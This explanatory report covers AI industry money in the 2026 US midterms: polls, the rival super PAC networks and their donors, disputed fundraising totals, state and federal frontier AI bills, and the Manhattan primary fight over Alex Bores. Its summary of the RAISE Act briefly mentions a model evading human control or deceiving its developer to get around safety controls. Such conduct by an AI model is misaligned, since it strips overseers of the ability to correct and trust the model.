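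Many of the results are mixed. In Annenberg's first survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and only 16 percent a negative one. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 percent agreed that using AI in science would make life better for the average person and 35 percent that it would make life worse, but 70 percent also expected harmful unintended outcomes. When YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings about AI, more picked "cautious" (54 percent) than "concerned" (47 percent). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

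The argument about China also has some support when people aren't asked what they would give up for it. Sixty-nine percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. In June, 43 percent told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Republicans cared more than Democrats, 54 percent to 34 percent.

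Most people put safety first when asked to choose between it and staying ahead of other countries. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23 percent said staying ahead was. In December 2025, Fox News found that voters favored a careful approach by roughly 80 to 20 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording of these questions somewhat favors caution, since "safely and responsibly" is hard to oppose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) stated the tradeoff more bluntly, and most voters still preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

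Annenberg's August report lists 43 percent of adults as expecting AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China," but the wording the Annenberg Public Policy Center published in May was "Relations between the United States and China." Respondents may have been worried about conflict with China rather than about the U.S. falling behind.

The argument over jobs looks even harder for the industry to win. In May, 65 percent of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI would decrease the number of jobs in the country, while 18 percent said it would increase it. In Gallup's polling, 79 percent expected AI to reduce jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition or illegal immigration. The best counterevidence is that people worry less about their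 own jobs. In Annenberg's first survey, only 29 percent of adults, or about four in ten of those who were working, were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI.

It is unclear whether any of these arguments would change minds, but Annenberg's repeat interviews suggest that many opinions are loosely held. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so many individuals changed their answers even though the average hardly moved. Some of those changes were only between "somewhat" and "very." Opinion clearly shifted only on data centers, where it moved against the industry.

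A proper test would have a random half of the sample hear the argument about China or jobs before answering. Campaign groups on both sides have good reason to run such tests before they buy advertising, but little incentive to publish results showing that an argument didn't persuade people.

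## Who pays for the AI super PACs?

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, raised most of the AI money in the midterms, each from a small number of donors. Leading the Future got nearly all of its disclosed money from one venture capital firm and one married couple. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network, but most of the money the network says it has raised came from donors it does not name.

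### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and announced itself later that month as a $100 million effort. Its two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto, also a spokesman for Fairshake, used to work for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and runs a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*.

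The network has the same structure as Fairshake. The main committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. As of late April 2026, the main committee had not reported buying any election advertising itself, according to an FEC complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter disclosure. A state-level committee, American Mission Florida, supports Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. A nonprofit, Build American AI, also promotes the industry's policies and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

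A super PAC network's separate arms let the same donors appeal to voters in opposing parties. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" while American Mission promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. The Public First network's arms did much the same.

| Donor | Committee that received the money | Amount by the end of March 2026 |
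|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ron Conway, technology investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| A company apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir | American Mission | $250,000 |
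| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |

The first two rows make up about 99 percent of the total. News reports often list Lonsdale, Conway and Perplexity beside the larger donors, which makes the network's support look broader than it is.

### Why do the totals range from $75 million to $140 million?

Politico reported on 3 May that Leading the Future had raised over $75 million. The group was claiming over $140 million, but the two figures count different things.

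Politico's figure matches the main committee's reported receipts. The committee took in $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The small gifts to Think Big and American Mission bring the total to about $76 million.

The $140 million is the group's own total for its whole network, including affiliates that do not disclose their donors. It probably also includes pledges not yet paid. The group claimed $125 million for 2025, when the main committee had reported only $50.3 million. By April the group's claim had grown by roughly $15 million, but the committee had received $25 million in the meantime, so the group had probably counted some of that money before it arrived. Tech Oversight (2026), a critic of the large technology companies, could not tell in April whether the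 new money was "additional" or payment of an earlier commitment.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) says the network reportedly launched with $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Brockman. If these were the original commitments, the firm and its founders had paid in full by the end of March, and the Brockmans had paid half.

A third figure, $125 million from FEC records, appears to be a mistake. Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. But Andreessen Horowitz seems to have given as a partnership, and FEC records can list a partnership's contribution under both the firm's name and its partners' names. Counting the $50 million once leaves $75.1 million, which fits the committee's reported receipts.

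Koltai repeated the $125 million figure in November, but it can't be right. She also reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. If it had received $125 million, it would have had $73 million left, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it finished with just over $20 million. The mistaken total happens to match the one the group claimed for its whole network in 2025, so the two can seem to confirm each other.

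The same error may have inflated a larger total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies and a few leading individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. If the organization used its earlier list, the true figure is closer to $130 million.

Leading the Future appears to have raised very little after March, since it had paid out $52 million and had $20 million left. Its cash fell from about $51 million to $31.5 million during the second quarter, a drop nearly equal to the $20 million it transferred to Think Big and American Mission. A spokesman for the Public First network said in October that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away." They do seem to have stopped giving, at least through mid-October, when the last pre-election reports end. But with $20 million unspent, the committee had little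 need to ask for more.

### The Public First network

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, lead the rival network. In 2025 they founded Public First Action, a nonprofit rather than a super PAC, to counter Leading the Future. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC, which mostly passes money to the other two.

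In April, Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash. By 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The only money whose donor is publicly known is Anthropic's first $20 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing more by then. About $60 million therefore came from others, and the public cannot check the total or learn who they were.

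Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift on 21 July. The company said that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). In its February announcement, it described the purpose as public education and the promotion of safeguards, but did not mention a ban on election spending (Anthropic, 2026). Many readers understood the gift as campaign money. Bloomberg Government's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

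Public First Action could easily have kept to the condition, because the $60 million from other donors is more than twice the $24.3 million that FEC filings show it gave its three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy received $15.4 million, Defending Our Values $7.9 million and Public First PAC $1 million.

Even so, the condition doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the elections. Its $40 million can pay for staff, research and issue advertising that other donors would otherwise have to fund, leaving more of their money for campaigns. The money may also help the group comply with the tax rule that politics cannot be the main activity of a nonprofit of this kind. Lawyers commonly take that to mean politics must be less than half of its spending, so every dollar spent on education allows nearly another dollar of election spending.

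Anthropic's leaders and staff gave the network money with no such condition. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, although OpenAI's president supports the opposing network. The PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and sent nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

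Adding up the receipts of the three super PACs would count such transfers twice. Excluding them, about $28 million had entered the network's super PACs by the autumn. In July, writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed listed $9.2 million raised and $20.8 million spent, which is impossible without large debts. Because super PACs report their spending sooner than their income, the nonprofit's latest transfers were probably still missing from the amount raised.

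| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| What the group says it raised | Over $140 million by April | Over $80 million by June, before Anthropic's second $20 million |
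| Money entering its super PACs, counted once | About $76 million | About $28 million |

Leading the Future had almost three times as much super PAC money as its rival. The gap is much smaller if both groups' own claims are accurate. Leading the Future claims $140 million, and Anthropic's July gift would have taken Public First Action past $100 million. Leading the Future is also more open about its donors, who are named for about $76 million of its total. Public First Action's named donations come to $40 million, all from Anthropic.

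### Smaller groups

Most of the other AI money went to groups with a narrower purpose. Meta funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). One of Meta's committees is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California.

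You Can Push Back, a super PAC founded by the billionaire cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million supporting Alex Bores in his New York primary. Larsen's money went to the candidate Leading the Future was trying hardest to defeat, even though that network had copied its model from the cryptocurrency industry.

Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that supports stricter AI rules. It relies on small donations from technology workers and had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, less than Ron Conway alone gave Think Big. On the other side, White House adviser David Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

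Anthropic also created an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. Anthropic's employees fund it, and it can give money directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Who did Leading the Future's super PACs pay?

The donors to Think Big and American Mission are mostly publicly known, but the firms that made and placed their advertisements are not. The two super PACs paid almost all of their money to two companies that seem to have had no clients outside the network.

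When Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint in May, 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4 percent of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. A filing by American Mission (2026) lists a $250,000 payment to Summit Ridge at a numbered mailbox in Reno.

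Summit Ridge supposedly supplied television production, digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website work and even banking fees within months of its creation. A long list of services doesn't prove that a company is a front, since campaign groups often hire a firm that then hires others. But Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company, and the only other client it found for Summit Ridge was Leading the Future's own committee in Florida.

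According to the complaint, the two companies are extensions of the super PACs, not independent suppliers. If that's correct, the law requires the super PACs to report which firms actually did the work. Campaign Legal Center suggests a motive in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Consultants usually work for one party, and its politicians may object if those consultants also work for a network that helps the other party. Some consultants may also not want to be associated with an unpopular industry.

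The payments grew considerably after May. By late October, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's Intercept article. These add up to $38.7 million, although the article gives the total only as over $30 million. Think Big's figure is slightly more than the $20.5 million the group is known to have received, so the figure may include unpaid bills.

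Leading the Future did not answer the Intercept's questions, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint, because it did not have enough commissioners to act. The companies' registration dates and the shares of spending come from public records, so the dispute is mainly about whether the companies did the work themselves. Campaign Legal Center also made similar complaints outside the AI industry, against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and a Republican congressional candidate in Texas.

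### What do the companies say?

When Leading the Future launched, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said that with the wrong policies the United States could lose the future of AI, and with it "America's economic strength and national security." The firm invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, so it would also benefit financially from lighter rules.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Campaign Legal Center's complaint does not list the company among Leading the Future's donors, and OpenAI did not immediately answer Fortune's questions about the launch. Brockman, its president, gave his own money. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, criticizing the results more than Brockman's gifts. Calling the network "OpenAI's super PAC" is therefore misleading, but voters could reasonably see a connection because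 the company's president and one of its investors supplied so much of the money.

Anthropic donated as a company and explained why. In February it said that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards while few organized efforts existed on the other side. By July it was arguing that AI models had advanced so quickly that rules requiring companies to disclose the models' risks were no longer enough. As an example, it said its own Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

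Critics suggest that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. The company replies that effective regulation would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller competitors. Such rules would impose costs on Anthropic, but they could still help it if a newer rival found those costs harder to bear, or if customers came to value a record of supporting safety. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz could each believe in the policies they support and also profit from them.

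Of the two AI companies linked to the campaign groups, Anthropic gave $40 million of company money but barred its use in elections, while the complaint lists no donation from OpenAI to Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife personally gave 25 times as much as Amodei to super PACs in the two networks.

### Lobbying

Companies can also lobby Congress after the election, whoever wins. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures that the reform group Issue One gave NPR. That is close to the $52 million that Leading the Future had paid out by the end of its campaign, though Meta and Alphabet also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

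Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $1.02 million. At those rates, Anthropic's $40 million in political gifts would pay for more than six years of its lobbying, and the Brockmans' $25 million would pay for about six years of OpenAI's.

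## What laws do these groups want, and where do those laws stand?

Leading the Future and the Public First network both say that Congress should regulate AI, and CNBC reported in July that they agree on some rules, such as protecting children online. They disagree mainly over preemption. Leading the Future wants one set of national rules to override state laws, while the Public First network has fought attempts to override state laws before Congress has passed a law strong enough to replace them. By December 2026, several states had laws on the most powerful AI models, but Congress had not passed one.

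### New York's RAISE Act

The state law at the center of the campaign was New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-sponsored as a state legislator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties fall on developers of these models whose revenue, counting affiliated companies, was more than $500 million the year before.

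These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they reduce that risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

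Each company writes its own framework, so New York does not decide how safe a model has to be. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

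Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. A model deceiving the company to get around safety controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

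The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company in the top tier, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but these fines do not apply to them.

New York's legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fines by 90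 percent. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Leading the Future supports the weakened law and spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

The amendments brought New York's law close to California's SB 53, which has the same $500 million threshold and caps fines at $1 million per violation. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the first half of 2026.

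Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

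### Attempts to override the states

The first big attempt at preemption would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported.

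Trump turned to executive action on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it, so Trump's order worked indirectly. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

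On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a similar law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that existing federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

Broadband Breakfast reports that neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling by late November. They may still have discouraged some states. Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department was suing, though the suit may not have been the reason. Federal pressure had less effect in Utah. The White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill, and he promised to keep working on the subject, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

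### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have set federal rules for AI and preempted state regulation of AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

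Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rules stricter than New York's in most respects.

| | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
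| Outside checks | The company explains how it uses outside evaluators | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers by licensed organizations |
| Loss of control of a model | Developer reports it if it causes death or injury | Developer reports it |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce secretary may suspend or restrict it for limited periods |
| Largest fines | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

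A large developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days would risk a penalty of $1 million in New York and $30 million under the federal bill. Both use the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so neither would cover a company that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing. The federal bill would let officials raise that threshold.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. Their attorneys general could also opt in to enforcing much of the federal act.

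On 19 November, after the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which the federal law overrides state laws that protect people less but leaves more protective ones in force. The July version worked more like a ceiling, since it stopped states from adding requirements in those three areas.

### Is one national law better?

Companies argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow AI development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

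The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. New York rewrote its law to match California's, so one framework could probably satisfy both, and New York may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The argument against a patchwork is stronger as a prediction, because other states don't have to copy California. It is also stronger for companies that build products on other firms' models and must follow separate state rules on matters such as chatbots. These companies have the strongest complaint, but the FRONTIER Act would do little for them because it would leave many of those rules in place.

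The argument about China depends on how much the rules would slow companies down. According to the RAISE Act's findings, major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and requiring them to continue seems unlikely to decide a race between countries. Audits and suspension orders could slow a company down more, but they are in the federal bill, not New York's law.

Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would remove the only rules in force and put little in their place. Anthropic said it was funding Public First Action because the group opposes federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." The ten-year moratorium was such an effort, but the FRONTIER Act isn't, and its defenders can fairly argue that it would give New Yorkers more protection than the RAISE Act does.

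A better objection to the FRONTIER Act is that an administration that disliked the law could weaken it. A Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules, and only the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders. The administration could therefore write weak rules and never use the emergency power, while states would have lost the right to set stronger requirements. Letting state attorneys general enforce the act only partly solves this problem, because they would be enforcing the Commerce Department's rules.

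### Could the two sides make a deal?

The leaders of both networks have described something like a compromise on federal AI law. Brad Carson of Public First Action told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach," preempting state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said after the New York primary that his group would back candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

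Both statements are weak commitments. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act only after the requirement for outside audits was removed and the fines were reduced, so it is unclear whether it would accept the FRONTIER Act's tougher versions of both. Carson could call almost any bill less than comprehensive. A floor would also deny the industry most of what it wants from a deal, because every state could still have a stricter law.

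Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will write the bill after they take control in January. The current Congress's unfinished bills, including the FRONTIER Act, expire then. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's AI commission in the House, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing." He pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set minimum federal standards.

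Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican help, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward light rules. The threat could just as easily result in no federal law, which would leave state laws in place. Delay therefore suits the Public First network better than Leading the Future, at least while the courts leave those laws alone. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of Congress but thinks a federal standard is possible.

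### The CLARITY Act

The cryptocurrency industry's main goal is the CLARITY Act, which would divide regulation of digital assets between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, giving the smaller agency most of the control, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics see this as a way to avoid close supervision, while a Coinbase executive told NPR that even people who hate cryptocurrency should want it regulated. The House passed the bill in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favor (COIN360, 2026). A Senate vote to take it up failed on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes in favor, 50 against and 60 needed (Stablecoin Insider, 2026). Government ethics rules, illicit finance and the rewards that companies pay on stablecoins were still in dispute. The bill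 dies on 3 January 2027 if the Senate hasn't passed it. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought passage unlikely and a Democratic revision more probable.

### Did the polls ask about these laws?

The Politico poll asked people to choose between strict rules and broad principles, but the bills don't fit neatly into either category. The RAISE Act has some of both, since companies write their own safety rules and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. People who gave either answer might support it.

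The preference for federal over state rules in the Politico and Annenberg polls is weak evidence of support for preemption. Someone who answered "federal" might want a version of the FRONTIER Act that bars stricter state rules, a version that allows them, or a federal law that doesn't affect state laws at all. To measure support for preemption, pollsters would have to ask whether Congress should stop states from enforcing stricter rules, and ideally say what federal rules people would get in exchange.

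Many people's worries about AI also fall outside this dispute. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act deal with catastrophes, so neither would help a voter worried about her job or her electricity bill.

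## What did the money achieve in the primaries?

By the time Politico published its poll on 3 May, both AI networks had helped candidates win primaries, mostly with ads that did not mention AI. They spent $50.7 million on the year's congressional primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. They spent $21.3 million of that on one Democratic race in Manhattan, where the candidate they were fighting over lost to another supporter of AI safety rules.

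### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Texas and North Carolina voted on 3 March, and Illinois voted two weeks later. Texas offered the most openings because several members of Congress were retiring and the new district map created more races without an incumbent. The Texas Tribune counted more than $2.8 million from AI super PACs for seven congressional candidates there.

| Texas candidate | Super PAC | Spending by late March |
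|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (Republican) | American Mission | $747,000 |
| Tom Sell (Republican) | American Mission | $579,000 |
| Jessica Steinmann (Republican) | American Mission | $511,000 |
| Carlos De La Cruz (Republican) | Defending Our Values | Almost $480,000 |
| Alex Mealer (Republican) | Defending Our Values | $234,000 |
| Colin Allred (Democrat) | Jobs and Democracy | Close to $150,000 |
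| Jace Yarbrough (Republican) | American Mission | Almost $130,000 |

American Mission belongs to Leading the Future, and the other two super PACs belong to the Public First network. Judging by CNBC's July count of both networks' results, all seven candidates seem to have won their nominations, some in May runoffs.

Gober, a lawyer who used to work for Elon Musk's super PAC, got the most help. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. Its ad called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight." The closest it came to AI was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China."

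Fairshake's ads had avoided cryptocurrency in the same way. Many Trump voters were wary of AI, so mentioning it could have lost Gober votes. American Mission did not need to change anyone's opinion of AI because it had picked a candidate who already agreed with it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the strategy was to elect "kindred spirits." Gober would know who had paid for the ad even if his voters did not. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, said candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf.

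The Public First network's choices in Texas were harder to reconcile with its policies. Like the network, Allred wanted federal AI rules that left state laws alone. But Mealer told the Tribune she wanted uniform national rules and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state AI laws, a step the network had been fighting.

Leading the Future backed Republican Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Democrats Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Buckhout and Bean won. Jackson lost, though he was an unusual candidate, a former congressman who had served prison time for misusing campaign money. The Public First network backed Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, who also won.

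### Why did Leading the Future choose Alex Bores?

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old former computer engineer, represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. Jerry Nadler, who had represented the area in Congress for more than 30 years, was retiring, and the seat was safe for Democrats.

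Leading the Future objected to Bores mainly because he had pushed for a tougher RAISE Act than the one New York adopted. In an essay published shortly before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote that he learned on 16 November that the group had made him its main target. Three weeks later, the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR that a fairly junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous impact on AI law. She thought the super PACs had spent so much against one House candidate mainly to send a message to other politicians.

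The choice of district supports her view. Bores's main rival, fellow assembly member Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so defeating Bores was unlikely to produce a representative much friendlier to the industry. Leading the Future did not target Lasher. Bores had made AI regulation central to his campaign, so other legislators would understand why the industry had opposed him.

### What did the advertisements say?

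Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, started with AI policy, saying in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a patchwork of state rules. By late January the super PAC had switched to Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal deportation agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The new ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE." Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first ad in December and $326,000 on this one, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

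Bores sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop running the ad. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to let immigration work into a Justice Department contract he did work on. His time at Palantir overlapped with the company's ICE contract. City & State (2026) found that he left in March 2019, a few months before ICE renewed the contract, after lining up a job at another company. The ad was right that he had earned money at a company that served ICE, but nothing on the public record shows that he built the agency's tools.

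The attack was also awkward for Leading the Future because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big. The network was criticizing a Democrat in Manhattan for supposedly helping with deportations while promoting a "Trump conservative" in Texas. In both races it campaigned on the issue most likely to move that party's primary voters instead of on AI.

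Bores's opponents also criticized him over his supporters' money. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." A City & State (2026) review of campaign filings found that only 12 percent of the money given to Bores's campaign came from district residents. By early June, Anthropic employees had given him $186,000. OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, even though their company's president was helping to fund the attacks on him.

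### Who outspent whom?

Groups opposing Bores initially outspent those supporting him. When the Public First network made its first purchase for him in February, worth $450,000, Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early June, the supporting groups had spent $5.5 million and the opposing groups $4.2 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Spending for him then more than tripled in the last few weeks of the campaign.

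Reports of the final amounts range from $21.3 million to $29 million because they count different groups.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Leading the Future and Public First networks | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| All groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | Over $23 million | WYSU |
| Those groups and Chris Larsen's super PAC | About $27 million | Fortune |
| All AI and technology groups | Over $29 million | WYSU |

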